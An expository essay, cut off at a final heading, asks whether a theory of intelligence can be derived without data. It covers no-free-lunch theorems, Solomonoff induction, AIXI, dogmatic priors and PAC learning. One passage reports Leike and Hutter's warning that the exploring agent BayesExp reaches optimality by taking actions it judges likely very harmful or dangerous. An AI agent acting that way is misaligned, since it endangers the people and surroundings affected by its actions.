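# Can a theory of intelligence be derived without data? Learnability, inductive bias and generalisation as constraints

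## The question and the concepts it needs

A theory of intelligence is a general account of how systems, including animals, people and computer programs, turn experience into good predictions and decisions. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and philosophy disagree about how much of such a theory they can derive from mathematics alone and how much requires observing the world and running experiments on learning systems. Three facts are central to the disagreement: learning is possible only in some environments, every learning system has to favour some explanations over others before it has enough data to decide between them, and the systems that engineers train often handle new cases in ways that nobody predicted.

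In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, for a planet as well as for a billiard ball. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can write down an organism's fitness as a simple function of more basic traits, because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the surroundings. Ngo leaned towards the view that intelligence is more like fitness.

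*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) had asked much the same question eight years earlier. It defined the "intelligibility of intelligence" as the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as results in physics do, rather than being a collection of special-case solutions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was hopeful. He guessed that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming after the conceptual work. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby took the opposite view, describing the mind as a Swiss army knife of separate tools that evolution added one at a time. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár thought that the more intelligible intelligence is, the more we should expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual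 breakthrough, with little warning, and the better the chance that people could understand a powerful design well enough to show that it is safe.

The evidence Salamon and colleagues gathered modestly favoured intelligibility. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, as one would expect if more of the same structure gives more ability. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. But human brains do well at ancestral tasks such as navigation and badly at long mental arithmetic, which suggests they are specialised. The brain-size evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a design can improve with scale and still be too complicated for anyone to write down. Their stronger point is about the world outside the brain. If one kind of intelligence is useful for many learning tasks, those tasks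 must share regularities that it can use. The reason is a counting argument, which requires a few definitions.

### Three switches and a lamp

A panel has three switches and one lamp. Each switch is either off (0) or on (1), so the panel has eight settings, from 000 to 111, and hidden wiring determines whether the lamp lights at each one. A rule that assigns lit or dark to every setting is a Boolean function, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Somebody tries five settings and finds that the lamp stays dark at 000, 001, 010 and 100 and lights at 011. What will it do at 101, 110 and 111?

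A *learner* is any procedure that takes data like these and returns predictions or actions for cases it has not seen. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of rules from which it chooses. A learner for the panel might consider all 256 functions, or only the counting rules, under which the lamp depends only on how many switches are on. There are 16 counting rules, because each specifies whether the lamp lights for zero, one, two and three switches. Only two of them fit the five observations. Under one, the lamp lights when exactly two switches are on, and under the other, when at least two are. Both predict that the lamp lights for 101 and 110, but only the second predicts that it lights for 111.

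A learner that chooses "at least two" has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Considering only counting rules is also an inductive bias, and a much stricter one. A *prior* is an inductive bias that gives each hypothesis a probability before any data come in. Suppose a learner spreads half of its probability evenly over the 16 counting rules and half evenly over the other 240 functions. Two counting rules and six other functions fit the five observations, and the two counting rules then hold five sixths of the probability. The learner strongly favours counting rules, but more data could still change that.

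*Learnability* is whether some learner can reach low error across a whole class of problems with a stated amount of data and computation. If the wiring always follows a counting rule, four well-chosen observations are enough to identify it. If it may be any of the 256 functions, the learner has to try all eight settings. The gap is far larger with a hundred switches, where a counting rule takes 101 observations and an arbitrary function takes about 10³⁰.

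*Generalisation* is performance on cases outside the training data. The new cases may come from the same source, like the remaining settings of this panel, or from a different one, like a panel in another building. Success on one kind of case does not guarantee success on the other.

A narrow class may contain no rule that fits the data. If the real rule is "switches two and three are both on", the lamp will be lit at 011 but dark at 101, and no rule that only counts how many switches are on can fit both observations. Learning theorists call this underfitting. Overfitting can happen when the class is so large that some rule in it fits almost any data, so the fit is no evidence for that rule. Choosing a small class guards against overfitting, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which this does not help.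 An unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people guess that it sends every number to itself, and so 0 to 0. But the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, in arithmetic modulo 19, fits the same three points and sends 0 to 9. The first rule is a straight line, from a class of 361 linear rules. The cubic belongs to a class of the same size, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². Neither the data nor the size of the class favours the line, so the preference for it comes from the person guessing.

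### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that every learner does equally well on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible target functions. Loosely, learner A outperforms learner B on as many targets as B outperforms A.

With five of the panel's eight settings known, 2³ = 8 functions remain, one for each way of filling in the last three answers. Learner A follows the rule "at least two switches on" and predicts a lit lamp at all three unseen settings. Learner B follows the rule "switches two and three both on" and predicts dark, dark, lit.

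| The lamp lights when | 101 | 110 | 111 | A's correct predictions | B's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the setting is 011 and no other | dark | dark | dark | 0 | 2 |
| two and three are on | dark | dark | lit | 1 | 3 |
| two is on, with exactly one other | dark | lit | dark | 1 | 1 |
| two is on, with at least one other | dark | lit | lit | 2 | 2 |
| three is on, with exactly one other | lit | dark | dark | 1 | 1 |
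| three is on, with at least one other | lit | dark | lit | 2 | 2 |
| exactly two are on | lit | lit | dark | 2 | 0 |
| at least two are on | lit | lit | lit | 3 | 1 |

Each learner's column adds up to 12 across the eight functions, an average of 1.5 correct out of three. A learner that tosses a coin also averages 1.5, and so does one that always predicts the opposite of A. At each unseen setting the lamp is lit under four of the eight functions and dark under the other four, so any guess is right half the time. Different results at the first five settings would change the rules in the left-hand column but not the average. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs observed, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain, and at any unseen input each output occurs in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them.

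Wolpert's own illustration uses cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learning methods. A scientist holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that best predicts the part held back. Averaged over all possible targets, a scientist who kept the *worst* method instead would do equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, remarks that no scientist would choose to keep the worst method, and that this preference must correspond to some assumption about which problems the world contains, though nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

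The result applies only to unseen cases, whereas most learning theorists average over all cases, including repeated ones, where memory alone helps. It also requires a suitable measure of error, such as counting each prediction as right or wrong. In a working paper, Wolpert noted that other measures, including squared error, do allow distinctions between learners a priori, that is, without observing the world. In the panel's example, a forecast of one half for an unseen setting has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, while a firm forecast of 0 or 1 averages 0.5 over the eight functions. The forecast of one half therefore has a lower average error, but it does not predict either outcome.

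Critics have mostly objected to the assumption that every function has equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, review the objection that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Weighting all 256 functions equally is the same as supposing that a separate coin toss fixed the lamp at each setting, and past tosses carry no information about later ones. Wolpert agrees that the equal weighting is not a claim about the real world. He treats it as a tool and puts more stress on a formula behind the theorem, in which performance is an inner product between a description of the learner and a description of the world. How well a learner does therefore depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. For the table, the inner product is the sum of each score times the probability of its row in the world being described.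 If panels follow only counting rules, and the last two rows are equally likely, A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5.

In 1996 Wolpert had gone further and argued that anyone who uses a particular learner must show that the world suits it or admit that its use has no formal justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald return the burden of proof to those who declare all learners equivalent. This seems right, since that claim relies on a uniform weighting, which needs justification as much as any other weighting does. They keep the weaker claim that, for every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This claim needs no weighting, and it shows that every such learner has a bias but not that all biases are equally good.

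The theorem does not specify which functions occur in the world, or how often. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, find that real data sets compress far better than random ones, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a single bias towards compressible problems would work in every domain of interest. Both claims are about which rows of the table should be given weight. It follows from the same arithmetic that a procedure that beats chance on many tasks must be exploiting regularities the tasks share, because tasks drawn evenly from all possible functions share none.

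### Hume and Mitchell

David Hume raised this worry in the eighteenth century, when he asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic can't justify it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that induction will keep working because it has worked so far already assumes induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch results to the first part of this argument, about logic.

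Ebtekar and colleagues consider a learner that has discovered the complete wiring of a thousand panels. It still knows nothing about panel 1,001 unless it starts with some bias about how the panels are related, because choosing the next function is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies. They apply this argument to evolution with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and each day a creature survives only if it returns the number it receives. On the first three days, the creatures receive 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains every function in equal measure, the survivors do no better than chance on day four, however harsh the selection has been. Selection can therefore strengthen a bias already present in the initial population, but it cannot create one if the population starts out uniform.

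The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the argument to builders of learning programs in 1980. In the wording that Gordon and desJardins quote, he defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". He argued that a program without bias cannot go beyond the instances it has seen. On the panel, such a program would keep all eight surviving functions and take a majority vote, which would tie four to four at every unseen setting. Any learner therefore needs bias to generalise, however well it is engineered.

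### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says a theory of intelligence is possible may mean that theorists can state it a priori, from mathematics and definitions alone. They may mean, more weakly, that theorists can state it conditionally: if the world has a certain property, then a learner with a certain bias will generalise this well from this much data. Or they may mean that a theory exists but researchers can find it only by experiment, because nobody can work out in advance which properties the world has or which biases a trained system will have.

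The no-free-lunch theorem affects some of these claims much more than others. It rules out one a priori ambition entirely. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between fitting the training data and doing well outside them, so anyone who relies on that link is assuming something about the physical universe. But the theorem is itself a fairly informative a priori result about learners, so the theory does have some a priori content.

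The problem of induction does not affect conditional claims. "If the panel follows a counting rule, four well-chosen observations are enough" is true in every possible universe, though it is useful only in some. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this point to defend ordinary learning theory. They argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions, and that the theorems show these methods do well relative to whatever model the user supplies. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that every induction needs some assumption, but that it does not follow that all inductions need the same one. This view is closer to how scientists work, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that it does not solve the problem, because each local assumption still needs its own support.

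Intelligence could be like fitness in Ngo's sense and still have a good conditional theory. Population geneticists have compact equations for how a gene spreads once they know its effect on fitness, but they cannot derive that effect.

People still confuse these claims in public argument. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted the no-free-lunch point that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, able in principle to learn anything computable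 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, respond in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes formally that "general learning" has no meaning until one fixes a distribution of tasks.

That moral is correct, but it does not settle the argument for either side. A Turing machine can run any of the 256 rules for the panel but still has to choose among them, so Hassabis's point about what brains can compute does not show that they can learn it from a realistic amount of data. On the other side, the problems that people can handle may be a negligible share of all functions and still include nearly everything that the physical world produces. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, separately from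 the theorem, that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This argument works only if effort spent on one task does not help with the next, which is false wherever tasks share regularities. The exchange also does not settle whether a short theory could describe the problems that people do handle.

Researchers hold roughly four views. Some look for the core of the theory in mathematics alone, and their ideal is universal induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by the length of its program. Others start from efficiency and ask what a learner with limited data and computing time can achieve, and on which classes of problem. Experimentalists measure trained networks and expect to find laws from the measurements. Sceptics, including Ngo, doubt that any compact theory exists. The four groups disagree about what makes the world learnable,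 which inductive biases neural networks have, and whether a learner can acquire useful biases without real-world data. They also disagree about whether anyone can predict generalisation before observing it, and about which intelligent systems the constraints rule out.

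## The case for a theory from mathematics alone

The most developed theory of this kind is universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It uses a single prior that covers every pattern a computer program can produce and gives more weight to patterns with short programs. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes this as a union of Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. Marcus Hutter also extended the theory from prediction to action, and he and Shane Legg used it to define a numerical measure of intelligence. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on the subject, think that Solomonoff's proposal may be a rigorous solution to the problem of induction.

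### Solomonoff's prior

The construction begins by writing all observations as one string of bits, so that learning becomes predicting the next bit. The five results from the panel, in numerical order of the settings, make the string 00010. The construction also uses a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. This one reads its program from left to right and cannot erase what it has printed.

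For any string x, consider all the programs that make the machine print x, whether or not it then prints more. Each program counts only up to the last bit that the machine has to read before x is complete. A program p with n(p) bits has the weight 2⁻ⁿ⁽ᵖ⁾, and the prior probability of x is the sum of these weights:

M(x) = Σₚ 2⁻ⁿ⁽ᵖ⁾

A weight of 2⁻ⁿ is the chance that n tosses of a fair coin produce one particular program. M(x) is therefore the chance that the machine prints x when its program comes from coin tosses. After seeing x, the learner assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

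Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses the example of a string of ten zeros. In the programming language Python, a program that prints zeros for ever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever takes several more. If the two programs were 20 and 26 bits long on some machine, and no others were considered, their weights would be in the ratio 64 to 1, and the learner would give another zero a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. Both programs print the ten zeros, so the difference in weight comes entirely from their lengths.

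Some programs print x and then run for ever without printing anything else, so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than M(x). Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities to remove this shortfall, and the figures below use the rescaled values.

### How quickly the predictions improve

The main theorem is about a learner that faces an unknown source μ. The source can be any computable rule that gives a probability for each next bit. It may be deterministic, like the digits of pi, or random, like a biased coin. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities.

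Because that program is among the ones that contribute to M, the prior gives every string at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true source gives it. Now suppose that a forecaster pays a penalty at each step, equal to the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the bit that came. A learner with Solomonoff's prior will pay at most K bits more in total than a forecaster who knew the source from the start, however long the string. A standard inequality converts penalties of this type into squared errors. If Mₜ and μₜ are the probabilities that the learner and the source give to a 1 at step t, and E stands for the average over what the source might produce, then

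Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

up to a small constant. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state the bound without dividing by two, because they add the errors for both possible next bits.

For a source of 1,000 bits the right-hand side is about 347. This limits the total over an infinite future, so the errors must shrink toward zero. A forecast that is off by a half adds 0.25 to the total, so the learner can expect to make fewer than 1,400 errors that large. Errors of a tenth add only 0.01 each, so the bound allows nearly 35,000 of them. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a bound on the total also does not show when the errors will occur.

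The figure depends on which universal machine measures the program lengths, but the effect of that choice is limited. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first reading a translating program. If the translator takes 100 bits, every complexity rises by at most 100 bits, and the bound rises by at most about 35, from 347 to roughly 381. Supporters rely heavily on this result, the invariance theorem, when they call the prior objective.

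### An agent and a measure of intelligence

Hutter's agent AIXI, introduced in 2000, combines this prior with a rule for acting. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's universal prior gives each computable environment e the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾, and the agent updates these weights as observations come in. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less. The definition doesn't refer to vision, language or any other particular skill.

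*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Its example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. To score well with both fair and biased coins, the player has to learn from earlier rounds. Always guessing one head wins half the rounds if the coins are fair, but only 18% if each coin lands heads nine times in ten. A player who keeps count and switches to guessing two heads can win 81% of rounds with the biased coins.

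The formal version adds up an agent's results over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σₑ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾ × V(π, e)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and V(π, e) is its expected reward in environment e, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much. AIXI has the highest possible score almost by definition, since it maximises this same sum. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments because no computer could run them as tests, and because most of them would have too little structure for any agent to learn. Even so, Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a program can only approach the score in the limit, never calculate it exactly, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

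### Whether this answers the no-free-lunch theorem

Lattimore and Hutter replace the theorem's uniform average over problems with Solomonoff's prior and prove that, when the set of cases is large enough, some learner does better than chance. They themselves call the proposition "extremely weak". Their learner predicts that the lamp will light if it has lit at every setting so far, and otherwise makes a guess that is right at least half the time on average. It beats chance only because the prior gives substantial probability to the lamp lighting at every setting.

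Their second result is better. It concerns a learner that chooses the simplest function that fits the training data. When the labelled cases are a small, random share of the total, its error rate on the rest is at most about twice the function's complexity divided by the number of labelled cases. If the function takes 1,000 bits to describe and the learner is trained on 100,000 cases out of a million, it gets at most about 2% of the others wrong, ignoring constants of a few hundred bits. This bound depends on the labelled cases being chosen at random. Suppose a panel has four switches and its lamp lights exactly when switch one is on. A learner trained only on the eight settings with switch one off will probably predict that the lamp never lights, and so be wrong about the other eight.

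None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds for the uniform average. Preferring Solomonoff's average depends entirely on a bias towards simplicity. Assuming computability excludes nothing, because every function on a finite set of cases is computable, including all 256 for the original panel. The bias is strong, since fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Lattimore and Hutter accept that it is a bias but call it universal, on the grounds that it favours no kind of structure over any other.

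Supporters have a stronger case with endless sequences. The theorem then requires only that the source be computable, and simplicity affects only how long learning takes. A source that tosses a fair coin for every bit is computable and has a very short program. It is the sequential counterpart of the uniform average. Solomonoff's learner soon forecasts one half at every step for this source, and no learner could do better. It therefore gains over a learner with no bias wherever there is computable structure, and loses very little where there is nothing to learn. This is a good reason to prefer it, even if the world is not simple.

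Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the world is computable. This condition is unusually weak, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls it a real inductive assumption. He quotes a joke by the statistician Mark Schervish, that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The theorem is useful to a finite learner only if the source's complexity is also modest. If describing the source takes 10¹⁵ bits, the bound permits large errors for longer than a human lifetime.

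### Putnam's diagonal argument

The argument can do without the assumption about nature. The bound on penalties relative to any one computable predictor holds on every sequence, computable or not. A mixture of all computable predictors therefore does nearly as well as the best of them, whatever the world is like. If people can only build computable predictors, this guarantee seems to be all anyone could ask for. Sterkenburg compares this argument to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that induction will succeed if any method can.

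The mixture itself, however, is not computable. The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. If the predictor gives a probability of at least one half to the first bit being 1, we make that bit 0, and otherwise we make it 1. We choose each later bit in the same way, after giving the predictor all the earlier ones. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor and comparing its output with one half at each step. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. If it always gives 1 a probability of one half, for example, the sequence is simply all zeros.

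So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Leonid Levin gave Solomonoff's theory a rigorous form that avoids part of the difficulty. He enlarged the class of hypotheses to include programs that may stop producing output, and he required only that a computer be able to approximate each probability from below. This larger class contains universal members. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves by a second diagonal argument that a computer cannot approximate the ratio from below. It can only produce estimates that eventually converge, and each estimate may be worse than the one before. Anyone who needs a forecast must stop at some estimate, and if the rule for stopping is computable, so is the resulting predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

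Supporters reply that the theory is an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff called it "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg thinks this gives almost no guidance, because every computable method, including a spam filter or a chess program, would count as an approximation for some choice of machine and some limit on computation.

Putnam's result may still matter less in practice than in principle. To produce the sequence that defeats a predictor, the environment has to run that predictor, or something equivalent, at every step. An environment with less computing power than the learner can't do that. The problem is more serious when the environment includes other learners, such as rival traders or opponents in a game, that may be able to model the learner.

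### Which universal machine?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and the construction doesn't specify which machine to use. Neth distinguishes "natural" machines, on which a sequence of all zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones, from "gruesome" machines, on which the second sequence is simpler. After seeing ten zeros, a learner that uses a gruesome machine will expect a one.

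Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, and any order one chooses for them, some universal language ranks them in that order. He also argues that no language is simplest in itself. Each language describes its own programs directly but needs a translator for programs in other languages, so each is simplest by its own standard.

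The invariance theorem partly answers this objection. Muhlstein's construction lets a critic choose the language after seeing the data, but if a scientist fixes a language beforehand, its descriptions are longer than another language's by at most the length of a translator. That extra length matters little when there is plenty of data. But Lattimore and Hutter put the constants in their own bounds at around 100 to 500 bits, and the complete wiring of the three-switch panel takes only eight bits to describe. For a problem that small, the theory gives no reason to prefer one completion of the table to another until someone has chosen a language.

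Neth grants that all versions of Solomonoff's prior almost surely come to agree in the long run. He objects that supporters can't appeal to this agreement while also relying on computable approximations of the prior. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. Agreement in the limit requires that they exclude the same things. When they don't, a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart shows that one of the two must give positive probability to their moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Requiring all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences would rule out some computable worlds in advance, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

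The choice of machine harms an agent far more than it harms a predictor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". The construction takes any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and defines an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives this punishing environment a weight of one half and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

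With ε at 0.1, the punishing environment has ten elevenths of the total weight. As long as the agent obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no evidence changes that proportion. Disobedience has an expected value of at most one eleventh, or about 0.09. The agent will therefore do nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to bring a reward above 0.1. Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the expected punishment keeps it on a policy that earns a third of the possible reward.

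The change to the prior is small. Every environment except the punishing one keeps at least a twentieth of its old weight, a loss of at most about 4.3 bits. In pure prediction, that would add about 1.5 to the bound on total squared error. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecasts, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take.

No invariance theorem is therefore possible for AIXI. On the Legg and Hutter measure, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when a different machine sets the weights. With a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the machine, which is a notable concession because Hutter invented AIXI.

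To exclude the bad machines, Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators to and from some reference machine. This would exclude another of their constructions, the indifference prior, which makes every action look equally good for the first m steps but needs m bits of translation to do so. The rule would still allow the dogmatic prior when the dogma is simple, because its translators are then short in both directions. It also leaves open the choice of reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a neutral choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable weighting he sought does not exist.

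The alternative is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how the conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment failed, and recommends extra exploration. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. An earlier agent called BayesExp also explores enough to approach the best possible average reward, whatever the machine. Leike and Hutter warn that it does so by taking actions it judges likely to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also enter a trap it cannot escape and still count as optimal afterwards, because no policy does well there. Exploration works best in worlds where mistakes are reversible, and whether ours is such a world is an empirical question.

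### Does simplicity do any work?

Some critics accept the idea of a universal prior but doubt that Occam's razor has much to do with it. Sterkenburg points to a theorem that the same family of priors can be defined in several ways: by feeding fair coin tosses to a universal machine, by replacing the coin with any of a wide range of other random sources, or by averaging all the hypotheses with any computable set of positive weights. In the latter versions, the link between short programs and high probability disappears. Eventual success is guaranteed because every hypothesis has some weight. On this account, the theory amounts to advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks whether so much mathematics was needed to reach it.

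This goes slightly too far. Infinitely many positive weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, so any such prior must favour a few hypotheses and give little weight to nearly all the rest. The weights also determine how many errors the learner makes as it learns. Favouring simple hypotheses is one option, but the theorems do not show that it is the right one. Economists raise a similar objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which endorses Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that any rule of induction holds universally.

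Experiments support the idea that the networks engineers train are biased towards simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) relate this bias to Solomonoff's ideas in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Sterkenburg replies that they measured complexity with one particular compression method, so they found one particular bias, and somebody still has to work out which data it suits.

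Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes choosing hypotheses by weakness instead of simplicity. In his formal system, a hypothesis is a set of statements from a finite vocabulary. Its length is the number of statements in it, and its weakness is the number of consistent sets of statements that include it, so a weak hypothesis leaves many possibilities open. Short hypotheses are often weak, but one specific statement can exclude more than two vague ones, so the shortest hypothesis that fits the data is not always the weakest.

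Bennett then calculates the chance that a hypothesis that fits a known task will also fit a larger task containing it. If ten possible decisions lie outside the known task, a hypothesis that allows eight of them has a chance of 2⁸/2¹⁰, or one in four, and a hypothesis that allows six has a chance of one in sixteen. The chance does not depend on the hypothesis's length. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypothesis generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

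The proof assumes that all tasks in the formal system are equally likely. Bennett states this assumption, but a supporter of Solomonoff has no reason to accept it, since Lattimore and Hutter reject this uniform weighting of problems. The experiments are evidence that length can be a poor guide in one domain, but they don't show how often this happens elsewhere. Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, because adding or removing statements changes how many sets include a given hypothesis. Bennett designed the system to avoid AIXI's dependence on an arbitrary machine, but somebody still has to choose the vocabulary.

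## The case for a theory built on what can be learned efficiently

Universal induction places no limit on how much computation a learner can use, and Hutter's agent AIXI would need more than any physical machine could supply. Other theorists prove theorems about which problems a learner can solve with a limited amount of data and a limited number of steps. The limits they prove apply to both brains and neural networks. On this view, mathematics settles a good deal about what an intelligent system can be, without any experiments.

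### Probably approximately correct learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the standard definition of efficient learning in 1984. A learner receives examples drawn independently from an unknown source and must predict new cases from the same source. An unlucky sample can mislead any learner, so Valiant asked only that a learner be *probably approximately correct* (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it returns must have an error rate of at most ε. He also required that the computing time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Sterkenburg (2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*) stresses that the number of examples may depend on the hypothesis class but not on the source, which can be any probability distribution.

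Suppose that the class H is finite and contains a correct rule. Then this many examples are enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of rules in the class. A rule counts as bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule fits any one example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound. Any learner that returns a rule consistent with that many examples is therefore probably approximately correct.

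Suppose a panel has 20 switches and a lamp that lights exactly when every condition in a list holds, such as "switch 3 is on and switch 7 is off". Such a list is called a conjunction. Each switch can be listed as on, listed as off or left out, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. For an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the bound is (21.97 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 532 examples. The panel has 1,048,576 settings, so the learner needs to see only about one in 2,000 of them.

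Finding the rule is easy too. The learner starts with all 40 possible conditions, an "on" and an "off" for each switch. Each time it sees the lamp lit, it deletes every condition that the setting violates. It never deletes a condition that belongs to the real rule, and the remaining list fits every example.

If the wiring can follow any function of the 20 switches, the class has 2 to the power 1,048,576 members. The formula then gives about 14.5 million examples as sufficient, nearly 14 times the number of settings. A learner that guesses at unseen settings gets about half of them wrong, so it must see about 90% of the settings to reach a 5% error rate. If every setting is equally likely, that still takes roughly 2.4 million random examples. An accurate bias towards conjunctions therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of several thousand.

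Often no rule in the class is perfect, and the learner can then only choose the one with the fewest errors on the data, a method called *empirical risk minimisation*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|H| / 2m). For the conjunctions, about 4,400 examples keep the excess within five percentage points.

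Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so their size doesn't help. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. On the three-switch panel, the counting rules have a VC dimension of 4. They can give any combination of labels to 000, 001, 011 and 111, but any five settings include two with the same number of switches on, and a counting rule must label those two alike. All 256 functions together have a VC dimension of 8. The central theorem of the field is that a class is learnable from a finite number of examples, whatever their source, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A class with few adjustable parameters can still have an infinite VC dimension, as the curves sin(αx) do with only one parameter, α.

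Sterkenburg uses the theorem to give a limited defence of Occam's razor. A class of rules with a lower VC dimension has better guarantees, which is a reason to prefer simple classes but not to prefer one rule over another within a class. His version avoids the dispute about universal machines because the VC dimension depends only on how the rules label cases, not on the language used to describe the rules.

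### When there is enough data but not enough time

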